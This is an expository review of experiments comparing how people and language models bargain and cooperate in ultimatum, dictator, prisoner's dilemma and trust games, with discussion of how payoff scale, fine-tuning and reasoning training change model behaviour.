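
People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered one another. With controls for round and personal characteristics, the difference is 3.8 points and statistically significant. Experience had a larger effect, since offers fell by almost a point per round in all three groups.

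Offering less did not earn people much. Human first movers averaged 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against people, but nearly all of the gap comes from the 11 games between people in which neither side earned anything. When the players reached agreement, first movers averaged about 56 points in both treatments. GPT-5.4 rejected 20 of the 130 opening offers in the second group, and its counter-offers, if accepted, left the human player with about 35 points.

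Participants may have offered GPT-5.4 less because they cared less about an AI's payoff, since nobody benefited from the points it received. If that were the only reason, offers should have risen when a person stood to gain from those points, but they hardly changed. Either participants gave little thought to the hidden beneficiary, or something other than the beneficiary's payoff lowered their offers to an AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first mover's strong position left little room for generosity to show. Many participants understood the payment rule but said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

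Human responders accepted unfair offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as unfair offers from other people. Acceptance rose by almost 12 percentage points when a refusal could hurt a third person. This looks like regard for that person, although the difference is based on few rejections of unfair offers, 18 in the second treatment and 3 in the third. It remains significant at the 5% level after accounting for repeated choices by the same participant.

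### Rejections that cost money

A second player who rejects an offer and then asks for less than it was worth loses money even if the counter-offer is accepted. Fu and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of concern for fairness. In games between people, 11 of 15 rejections lost money in this way, compared with all 18 in games against GPT-5.4. The difference is statistically significant, but it probably comes from GPT-5.4's offers rather than hostility to AI.

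GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 128 of its 130 opening moves in that treatment. A person who rejects 40 can get at most 100 points in stage two, which are worth 40, so any counter-offer above zero leaves them with less than they rejected. People's opening offers varied more, and a person who rejects a very low one can end up with more than it would have given them.

A negative weight on another person's payoff also cannot explain why people refused GPT-5.4's offers when its points went to nobody. Some may have treated the program like a person. Others may have hoped for more than 40 and learnt that this was impossible, which is consistent with acceptance being close to 100% in the later rounds of both AI treatments.

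GPT-5.4 also made costly rejections. It accepted 82% of unfair offers across the two treatments, but 40 of its 41 rejections were costly. If it refuses 30 points and proposes 42 for itself and 58 for the human player, after discounting it gets 16.8 points instead of 30, and the human gets 34.8 instead of 70. This rejection requires an envy weight α above 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's function, or a weight b below −0.375 in the linear function.

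A selfish agent that looks only one stage ahead would do much the same. It expects to keep all 100 points in stage two, worth 40, so as second player it holds out for 40. As first player it expects its opponent to hold out for 40, so it offers that. GPT-5.4's few other opening offers were 16 (the selfish solution), 36 (what the first player could secure in stage three) and 64 (100 minus 36). Its average counter-offers, 58 and 59, are close to the 60 that backward induction gives for stage two. This pattern suggests that the model worked from the discount factors, sometimes without carrying the calculation through to the last stage, so the rejections are weak evidence of envy or spite.

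*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* also appeared as a preprint in August 2026, with the same three authors. The preprint is almost certainly a later version of the Osaka discussion paper from April, so the two count as one experiment.

### When the AI represents a person

An earlier experiment, *Ultimatum Bargaining* by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, also looked at human beneficiaries. It found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Hanaki worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but together they suggest that people consider the person who receives an algorithm's earnings in some decisions.

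A much larger experiment found little benefit from representing a person. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 participants in groups of three. Every player was human and followed the same rules, but some were labelled as AI on their opponents' screens. Players did not know their own labels. The experiment therefore isolates how players respond to the label.

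In each of ten rounds, the group of three divided 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value as time passed. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 per round on average and players labelled human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. The final agreement included players labelled AI in 83.5% of rounds and players labelled human in 88.2%. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to smaller payoffs within agreements and 29% to exclusion from them.

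When players labelled human faced one opponent of each label, their first proposals offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. This gap could arise because they chose the "human" as a partner more often, not because they offered AI partners worse terms. A player who always offered nearly half the points to one partner and nothing to the other, and chose the "human" 58% of the time, would produce the same averages. In two-player agreements, people kept only slightly more with an AI partner, and the difference was not statistically reliable. But players labelled AI also earned less when all three players agreed, which a choice between partners cannot directly explain.

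Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI agents acted independently and others that people might have delegated their decisions to the agents. The gap was £0.16 per round in the first groups and £0.15 in the second. The data do not quite rule out a small difference, but they give little support to the idea that representing a person protects an AI agent from worse treatment. A person who sends an AI to bargain may therefore earn less because of other people's attitudes towards it.

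This agrees with the Osaka results, in which proposers did not offer more when the AI might earn money for someone, but the beneficiary did affect whether people rejected an offer. The harm to the other person is obvious when rejecting an offer, because a single choice can destroy what that person would have received. A proposer who offers a few points less may just see it as bargaining.

### What people expect of an AI delegate

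People may also have views about what an AI should do with someone else's money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate possible decisions from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Participants earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say. The ratings therefore measure a shared norm rather than what each participant would do.

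A norm can enter a player's utility much as envy or guilt does. In a simple function that Niszczota and Antoniou describe, a player who gives c when the norm is c* loses γ(c* − c)², where γ measures how much the player cares about the norm. If a dictator has £10 and the norm is £5, then

U = 10 − c − γ(5 − c)²

and the best gift is 5 − 1/(2γ), or nothing if that is negative. At γ = 0.25, the dictator gives £3. This function can therefore produce gifts between nothing and half, which neither the linear function nor Fehr and Schmidt's can explain. It also shows that people may give different amounts because they see a different norm or because they care less about the same one.

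In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate it was for a dictator to divide £10 in each of eleven ways. Some read that a person chose the division, while others read that the person had left the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, but every division that gave the recipient £7 or less received a lower rating when the language model chose it.

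Ratings ran from −1 to 1 in steps of two-thirds. The largest drop was 0.21, less than a third of a step, for a gift of £4. The rating of the equal split fell by 0.20, though people still considered it the best division. They may therefore object partly to handing the decision to a model at all, whatever it gives.

The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it would be to reject different offers in the ultimatum game. They did not judge rejections by a language model significantly differently from rejections by the person it represented. They also thought it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than from a person, but more appropriate to reject an offer of £6 or more if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a delegate should not give away too much of its client's money.

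By that standard, the language models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment that advised users to offer well over half the pie would be poor delegates, even if they seem generous. An AI that represents someone has to weigh its duty to its client against any regard for the other side, and we can't tell from its offers alone how it does this.

Whether people approve of rejecting an offer does not predict who will reject one. Niszczota and Antoniou contrast their results with a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues, in which participants rejected low offers from an AI more often than those from people, and high offers less often. In an older experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, participants reacted more strongly to low offers from people than from computers. The Osaka participants fall between these results. The experiments differ in what participants believed about the AI and in whether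 they played repeatedly, so they do not support a general claim that people are harsher or more lenient towards AI proposers.

### Equal averages, different preferences

In Osaka, GPT-5.4's opening offers averaged 40.4 points, close to the 41.7 that people offered each other, but they varied less. The model offered 40 in 253 of 260 games, while one in five offers between people was an equal split and most of the others were lower.

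The difference in spread affects who reaches a deal. Suppose half of a group of people offer 50 and the other half offer 30, while every copy of an AI agent offers 40. A responder who insists on at least 35 will reach an immediate agreement with half the people and all of the copies. A responder who insists on at least 45 will still reach one with half the people but with none of the copies. A preference weight fitted to the average offer of 40 also would not describe either half of the group. Those who offer 50 may dislike being ahead, and those who offer 30 may be selfish and wary of rejection.

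Proposers in the ultimatum game may make an offer out of generosity or because they fear rejection. Comparing their offers with what they give in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, helps separate these motives. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten language models with human proposers in both games. Four models were consistently more generous than people, but only five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five showed no sign that fear of rejection raised their offers, so even if their ultimatum offers matched the human average, it would be misleading to infer that they had the same motives as people.

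GPT-5.4 behaved uniformly in Osaka, where its prompt gave it only the rules and the history of the round, but AI agents can vary more than this. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than those of negotiations between people, so differences among the people who write prompts can carry over into the agents' behaviour. Qian and colleagues' own participants had quite different aims, a variety that a single model with a single prompt does not capture. In their written comments, 112 participants mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration.

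An agent's average offer also depends on who its opponents are. The people in Osaka changed their offers by less than 4 points out of 100 when they faced an AI, while some models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game changed theirs by more than 20. The games differ, but those models seem to react to an opponent's identity far more than people do. An agent that offers 45 to people and 35 to software has the same average as an agent that offers everyone 40, if half its opponents are people. If all its opponents were software, the first agent's average would fall to 35 without any change in its preferences.

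## How payoffs change what agents do

An agent's offers depend on the payoffs as well as on its opponent. A player with fixed preferences may be less generous when giving reduces its own payoff more. In the centipede game, for example, people passed more often when the game ended in an equal split than when it ended in nothing. An agent that learns from its payoffs may also carry habits from one game into the next. To tell these effects apart, a researcher has to know whether the payoffs changed while the agent was still learning.

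### Nine buyers and one seller

If one person in five is as spiteful as Levine estimates, spite should show up in many experiments. But in market experiments, people mostly behave as the selfish theory predicts. Levine therefore looked at a market experiment that Roth and colleagues ran under almost the same conditions as their ultimatum games.

Nine buyers bid for an object that is worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. If the seller accepts, she receives the highest bid, and a lottery picks the winner from the buyers who bid that amount. If the players are selfish, either the price is $10 or everyone bids $9.95. Participants played ten rounds, and by round 7 the price had reached $9.95 or $10 every time.

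Suppose a buyer who bids x gets the object with probability p. If she gets it, she earns 10 − x and the seller earns x. Otherwise, the seller and another buyer share the $10. If the buyer puts a weight b on everyone else's money, her expected utility is

p(10 − x + b·x) + (1 − p)·10b = 10b + (1 − b)·p(10 − x)

Her bid does not affect 10b, and 1 − b is positive whenever b is below 1, so she ranks bids by her own expected earnings, p(10 − x), whether b is 0.29 or −0.9.

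The weight drops out because the players always share exactly $10 between them. An altruistic buyer can help the others only by giving up a dollar for every dollar they gain, and a spiteful buyer hurts them most by earning as much as she can. The constant-sum centipede game works the same way. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a responder can give up $3 to destroy $7 of the proposer's money. The seller could destroy money in the market too, but at a price of $9.95 she would give up $9.95 to deprive a buyer of five cents, which she would do only if her weight were below −199.

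The derivation assumes that the object always sells, that bids do not depend on the bidders' types, and that the buyer cares equally about the seller and her rivals. A buyer who resented only the seller would want a lower price, but she could not lower it if two rivals were already bidding $10. Levine shows that the selfish outcomes are still equilibria whatever the mix of types, though he does not rule out other equilibria in which altruists and spiteful buyers bid differently.

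We can therefore learn almost nothing about an AI agent's preferences from its bids in this market. An agent that bids $9.95 may have any weight between −1 and 1, while one that bids $6 has probably misunderstood the game or expects its rivals to bid low.

Levine also suggests an experiment that would bring the ultimatum game closer to the market. When a responder rejects an offer, the experimenter could give the money to a third participant instead of keeping it. In Levine's model, a normal responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting $3 from a spiteful proposer who keeps $7. If she puts a weight of about −0.22 on the third participant's money, rejecting the offer and giving that person $10 is worth about −2.2 to her, so she now accepts. With his estimates, the spiteful type would also accept. But responders who want to punish the proposer should still reject. Researchers could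 run the same test on a language model by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### Larger pies for people

Multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change what agents do in Levine's model. A responder who rejects an offer of 20% of a $10 pie also rejects 20% of a $10,000 pie, and the same is true with Fehr and Schmidt's function. Levine uses the linear form as an approximation for small sums and says it would not suit large ones.

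Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues write in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* that experiments before 2011 had found little change in responders' behavior as the stakes rose. They ran their own experiment in villages in Northeast India, where they could afford much larger stakes relative to income. The 916 participants played for sums of 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, which Polachek and colleagues put at about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. To encourage low offers, they explained in the instructions that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

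The average offer fell from 24% of the smallest pie to 17%, 14% and 12% of the larger ones, but rose from about 5 rupees to about 2,400. Andersen and colleagues found that as the pie grew, responders became less likely to reject a given share, and rejection rates approached zero.

Larger payoffs can change how often an agent rejects offers even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose a mildly spiteful responder with b = −0.1 is offered 20% of a 20-rupee pie. Accepting is worth 4 − 0.1 × 16, or 2.4. With a precision μ of 0.5 per rupee, the logit formula gives a 23% chance of rejecting by mistake. With a 200-rupee pie, accepting is worth 24, and the responder almost never rejects. A responder with b = −0.5 becomes more likely to reject as the pie grows, rejecting 88% of the time with the small pie and almost always with the large one.

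The satisfaction of rejecting a mean offer may not grow in proportion to the pie. A responder who would give up at most 5 rupees for that satisfaction rejects 4 rupees out of 20 but accepts 40 out of 200. This explanation is more likely than the linear function, under which rejection rates near zero would mean that hardly anyone preferred to reject and that most rejections of small sums were mistakes. Mistakes can hardly explain all the rejections in Levine's data.

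The falling offers do not show that proposers became less altruistic, since a selfish proposer who expects fewer rejections will also offer a smaller share. The evidence is weakest for the largest stake. Only 24 proposers divided 20,000 rupees, and their offers did not differ significantly from those for 2,000 rupees.

### The same pies for language models

Polachek and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to ten language models between February 2025 and January 2026, and added a pie of 200,000 rupees. Each model's figure in the table is an average of roughly 200 to 300 ultimatum offers. The table uses the paper's model names, although the paper's list of API identifiers suggests that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5.

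| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 39% | 39% | 28% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 36% | 37% | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
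| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | under 1% | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 35% |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share at every step, and it offered very little to begin with. Araujo and Uhlig's models also differed in how they reacted to larger pies.

In the dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave away exactly half in all 300 runs with 20 rupees, exactly 20% in all 300 runs with 2,000 rupees, and half again in every run with 200,000 rupees. It is hard to see why regard for the receiver would drop and then recover as the stakes rose, so the model was probably reacting to the number itself or to how the number fitted the rest of the prompt.

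These jumps also mean that a researcher who tested only one pie size could conclude that GPT-5.1 was generous or that it was mainly being strategic, depending on the size. GPT-5.1 offered between 42% and 50% in the ultimatum game at every pie size. Its dictator gifts fell from 46% of 20 rupees to 13% of 2,000 rupees, then rose to 47% of 200,000 rupees. If the difference between the two games measures fear of rejection, that fear added 4 percentage points to the offer at 20 rupees, 30 at 2,000 rupees and 1 at 200,000 rupees.

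The prompt also gave the models conflicting instructions. It began by telling them to respond as if they were human and later recommended the lowest possible offer. In one example with 20 rupees, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning alternates between an offer of 1, as recommended, and the larger offers people usually make, before settling on 5.

Repeating one instruction in the prompt changed some models' offers more than raising the stakes did. In Polachek and colleagues' regressions, a second instruction to respond as a human, placed near the end of the prompt, raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.1's by about 21. Making the pie a thousand times larger lowered people's offers by about 14 points and any model's by at most 7.

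Nine of the ten models made lower offers, by up to 15 points, when told that they already owned 493 rupees. People's offers did not change significantly with their earlier earnings. Guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, a dislike of being ahead, does not easily explain the models' reaction. A proposer who feels such guilt should offer more after becoming richer, unless she assumes that the responder is just as rich.

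### Multiplying every payoff

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of payoff scale on its own, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. This is not a bargaining game because both players move at the same time. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and tells each player to minimise its total penalty. If both cooperate, each receives a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each receives 6. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives 10.

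The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In a single round, a player who gives the other's payoff a linear weight b should cooperate with a cooperator if b is above 0.25, and with a defector if b is above two-thirds. Multiplying every penalty by the same factor doesn't change either threshold.

Five models each played copies of themselves in five languages. One line of the prompt described each player as cooperative or selfish. The table shows how often they cooperated.

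| Model | Factor 0.01 | Factor 1 | Factor 1,000 | Range over all ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37–45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44–68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68–87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40–49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27–91% |

All five models changed their behaviour by more than chance would explain, but not all in the same direction. Most of the variation in cooperation came from differences between the models and from how each model responded to the language of the prompt. The interaction between model and scale accounted for three times as much variation as scale alone, so an average over the five models would hide most of the effect. Without Grok, the analysis no longer detected a shared effect of scale.

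Random error does not explain the pattern well. In the logit formula, choices approach a coin toss as payoffs shrink, but at the smallest scale Grok cooperated 27% of the time and Gemini 79%. The largest changes occurred with fractional penalties. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process these numbers differently because they are rare in text and split into different tokens. They also consider other possible causes, including the companies' training, a distorted imitation of how people respond to stakes, and parts of the prompt that stay the same while the penalties change. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

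The cooperation rates are a poor measure of altruism. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did this at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time as a "selfish" player and 7% as a "cooperative" one. Han and colleagues think Qwen and Grok may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators rather than with the partner in crime.

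A bargaining experiment could test whether a language model responds to the value of the pie or to the number that describes it. A researcher could ask the model to divide 20,000 rupees in one prompt and 2 million paise in another. The two amounts are equal, so if the model offers different shares, it is responding to the number and not to the stakes.

### Training with a shrinking or growing pie

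Han and colleagues changed the numbers in a prompt without retraining the models. Reinforcement learning instead uses payoffs to train the agent. In an early example, *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks to make and accept offers by playing against each other.

One network offered either an equal split or 10%, keeping 90% for itself, and another decided whether to accept. Each was rewarded only for its own share. The pie changed by a fixed factor after every round, and both networks received a penalty if they had not agreed within 20 rounds.

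With a factor of 0.9, the pie shrank, and the networks learnt to agree almost at once. With a factor of 1.3, they waited until close to the deadline, by which time the pie had grown to about 146 times its original size. Offers started low and became more equal as a game went on. By the final round of the growing game, the proposer chose the equal split 53% of the time.

Chang describes the waiting as cooperation and contrasts it with the selfish solution of the centipede game. But he also notes that the networks accepted at close to the best time for their own rewards. Self-interest is the more convincing explanation, because in the growing game, unlike the centipede game, neither player can take anything without the other's agreement.

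Suppose two selfish players alternate as proposer. In the last round, the responder accepts 10%, since the alternative is the penalty. One round earlier, the responder knows she will be the last proposer and can keep 90% of a pie that is 30% larger. That is worth 117% of the current pie, so she rejects even an equal split. In earlier rounds too, the player who will propose last always gains by waiting, and the other player turns down 10% because 10% of a later pie is worth more. Selfish players therefore wait until the last round.

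The equal splits near the end do not require altruism either. Ignoring the small penalty, a selfish proposer earns about the same from either offer if the responder accepts the low one about 56% of the time, because 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5. If the responder accepts it less often, the proposer earns more from the equal split.

Chang also trained networks to bargain over three issues at once, with a factor of 0.95. Late in training, the accepting network began to let negotiations fail, which left both sides worse off, and the offering network then conceded more. Chang interprets the failures as threats that a perfectly rational player would not carry out. They could also have been accidents, because in his earlier tests against programs that conceded over time, networks that had learnt to wait for better offers sometimes waited too long and missed the deadline. Either way, the reward gave the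 accepting network no reason to value the other side's loss for its own sake.

The trained networks nevertheless differed in ways that would affect their play in a new game. In the single-issue game, the accepting network receives only the current offer and the round number. If the offer is expressed as a share of the pie, these inputs don't show whether the pie is growing or shrinking. A network trained on the growing pie would then probably keep rejecting offers if moved to the shrinking game, even though only about 14% of the original pie would be left by round 20. Its repeated rejections could look like spite to an observer.

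## How training changes dispositions

Chang's networks learnt only from their own payoffs, but a language model goes through several kinds of training before anyone asks it to bargain. It learns to predict text, and then its developers tune it on human ratings and worked examples. Many developers also reward models for reasoning their way to correct answers, and some researchers train them to bargain for profit. Any of these stages could change how much weight a model seems to put on another player's payoff. The best way to isolate the effect of one stage is to compare versions of a model that differ only in that stage.

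### Text prediction and human ratings

Text prediction trains a model to predict the next token of a document. The documents include stories about generous and mean people, as well as the literature on the games themselves, and the model has to learn to continue all of them. This training therefore probably teaches it to imitate many dispositions, and the wording of the prompt affects which one appears.

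In the next stage, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Raters tend to prefer helpful and polite answers, but their ratings don't measure a second player's payoff. Training could still lead to generosity, either because the model extends its helpfulness to everyone in a prompt or because raters like generous answers. Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback explains why some models cooperate so readily, and Araujo and Uhlig similarly attribute very generous offers to politeness. Both pairs of researchers infer this from how finished assistants behave.

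Researchers could test the effect of this tuning directly by giving a model the same dictator and ultimatum choices before and after it. The earlier version might continue the instructions instead of answering, so researchers would need to read the probabilities of the possible answers and check that both versions can correctly identify who gets what. If tuning raised gifts to the user but not to strangers, it would probably have taught the model to please users.

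Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, measured cooperation in GPT-4o, a finished assistant. They had it play three games with six sets of payoffs each, ran every version 50 times, and compared the results with van Leeuwen and Alger's data on 112 people. The model had to give short answers with no room for reasoning.

When the first mover cooperated in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in return 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. With one set of payoffs, each player got 45 points if both cooperated, while a second mover who defected against a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. A second mover who cooperated gave up 45 points to give the first mover only 35 more. GPT-4o still made this choice in 90% of runs. No linear weight below 1 on the other player's payoff can explain this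 choice, but a guilt weight β above 0.56 can. Lu and colleagues' fitted β was 0.61 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.24 for people.

Guilt could explain these results, but so could a fixed rule of always returning cooperation, regardless of how many points that loses, which Lu and colleagues also suspect. With another set of payoffs, returning cooperation lowered GPT-4o's score by just 5 points and raised the other player's by 55, yet GPT-4o did it only slightly more often, 98% of the time.

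OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in these games, although they did accept ultimatum offers. They too were tuned to be helpful assistants, so this tuning does not guarantee that a model will be generous in games.

### Learning from solved games

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. The answers can come from people, as they did for Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of human choices. Lu and colleagues contrast Centaur with their own model, for which they calculated the answers from a utility function.

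They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas each. One version learnt from the choices of a player who maximises its own expected payoff. The other learnt from a player with the moral term described earlier:

U = (1 − κ) × (expected own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

κ was set to 0.5. Both players assumed that opponents would cooperate as often as people had in the experiment. Each training answer included its calculation. In one example for the self-interested version, mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 34. A selfish player should always defect when moving second. When moving first, it should cooperate if 28% of second movers return cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection, because cooperating then earns 47.16 on average and defecting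 earns 43.72.

To teach the types apart, the researchers filled 80% of each training set with games in which the intended type would choose differently from an altruist, an inequality-averse player and the other alternatives. The two versions then played the same games as the original GPT-4o:

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
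| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Shares the return | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The difference in returning cooperation is strong evidence that the examples changed how the model plays, because both versions started from the same model and trained on the same kind of game. The moral version also responded to payoffs in a way that GPT-4o did not. It returned cooperation in every run with five of the six sets of payoffs, but in 32% of runs with the other set, where returning cooperation means losing 45 points to give the other player 35. With those payoffs, two players who always cooperate get 45 points each, but they average 50 across the two roles if they cooperate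 when moving first and defect when moving second. The moral term therefore gives no reason to return cooperation in that game.

Outside the training game, neither version followed its utility function closely. In Lu and colleagues' ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points, and each gets 10 if the responder rejects the offer. Under both utility functions, the responder should accept every offer in the table below. The last column gives the linear weight that a rejection would imply.

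| Points offered | People accept | GPT-4o accepts | Self-interested version accepts | Moral version accepts | Weight implied by rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% | below −0.60 |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% | below −0.45 |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% | below −0.33 |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% | below −0.23 |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% | below −0.14 |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% | below −0.07 |

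Training on selfish choices thus made the model reject more offers. The self-interested version's rejections in this table are consistent with spite, with a weight of about −0.3, but the same version often shared money in the trust game, where a selfish second player would keep it. It shared 82% of the time when it gave up 40 points and the other player gained 40, but only 36% of the time when it gave up 10 and the other player gained 50. Neither altruism nor spite would make a player more willing to share when it has to give up more and the other player gains less.

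The fitted weights show only part of this. Lu and colleagues estimated an envy weight of about −0.03 for the self-interested version, although a player would need an envy weight above 0.07 to prefer rejecting 15 points. Its estimated guilt and moral weights were 0.22 and 0.17, although its training examples came from a player with neither. The moral version came closer to its intended moral weight (κ), with an estimate of 0.41, but it also had a guilt weight of 0.44, which it was not trained to have.

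The trained versions may have learnt habits that suited the training game. The self-interested version cooperated first in every run, even though defecting would have earned it more if its stated beliefs were correct. Lu and colleagues think this happened because the training data included many examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. They tested the trained versions under the same conditions as GPT-4o, including a limit on answer length that probably stopped the versions from writing out the calculations they had learnt.

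### From games to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the training carried over to decisions that did not resemble the games. In one scenario, a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The researchers told the model to imagine being in the car with a relative or a coworker, and to rate how likely it would be to buy a car programmed to save the most lives.

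The self-interested version's ratings averaged 87.5 out of 100 with a coworker in the car but 20 with a relative. The moral version's averaged about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues take the drop from 87.5 to 20 as a sign of self-interest. But the self-interested version also rated a car that always protects its passengers at 0 with a relative on board and about 1 with a coworker. A selfish passenger should want that car in both cases, because their own life is at stake.

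A pricing game gives a clearer prediction. Two firms with a unit cost of 1 choose prices over 300 rounds. In a single round, selfish firms would charge 1.47, while the price that maximises their joint profit is 1.93. A firm with the moral utility function takes into account what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, which pushes its price towards 1.93. With κ at 0.5 and the experiment's demand function, two such firms would settle at about 1.71.

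The moral version charged less than the self-interested version, and often less than 1.47 when the prompt encouraged lower prices. Low prices benefit customers, but the utility function gives customers no weight. The training therefore affected behavior in a new setting, but the model did not apply the calculation behind the training there. The model may have come to associate the examples with morality in general, and then set prices that seemed decent. The price differences are also uncertain because there were only three runs for each combination of pairing and prompt.

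### Training models to reason

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. These rewards don't depend on another person's payoff, but they could still change how models play games, either by making them calculate their own best move or by leading them to treat a social situation as a problem with one right answer.

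In 100 trials of each game, Li and Shirado compared four models that answer directly and their counterparts that reason first. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them up so that the partner receives 200. In the public goods game, four players can each contribute 100 points, which are doubled and divided equally among all four.

| Direct model → reasoning counterpart | Dictator gift | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good |
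|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning version gave or cooperated less in every comparison, but only the Claude comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning. Among the models that were cooperative without reasoning, Claude also had the smallest declines in the two cooperation games. Li and Shirado assume that the other pairs share much of their training because the companies released them close together. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, and could have changed more than the reasoning.

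Reasoning can reduce cooperation without further training. When GPT-4o had to write 15 reasoning steps before deciding in the public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. In another test, the researchers asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again, and cooperation fell by about 58%. But the tests may have affected the answers in ways other than by adding reasoning. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o generated included ensuring its self-interest. In the reflection test, the model may have taken the request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Asking a model to reconsider after it chose to defect would provide a control for this.

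The dictator results suggest that o1 had not simply become selfish. It gave nothing in 16% of trials, so its overall average of 42% means it gave an average of about half in the rest. A player with enough guilt to split the money as a dictator could still refuse to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if it expected its partner to keep the points. With β = 0.6 and no envy, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 56% likely to cooperate. Reasoning could therefore have made o1 more pessimistic about its partner without reducing its regard for others. Li and Shirado did not ask the models about their beliefs, but o3-mini and o4-mini expected little cooperation in Lu and colleagues' games.

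The punishment results do not fit a general shift towards spite either. When a player had taken points from someone else, o1 gave up points to punish them in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 81%, while DeepSeek's rose from 95% to 100%. The models' stated minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game fell slightly for o1 (from 10% to 7%) and Gemini (from 9% to 8%), but rose from 10% to 22% for DeepSeek-R1. With extended thinking on, Claude also demanded more in the ultimatum game and punished more on others' behalf.

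Li and Shirado speculate that reasoning models inherited a zero-sum outlook from techniques first developed to beat people at poker. A player with that outlook would give up 6 points to remove 30 from a rival. When a partner failed to cooperate with it, o1 did this in only 4 of 100 trials, which looks more like indifference than a zero-sum outlook.

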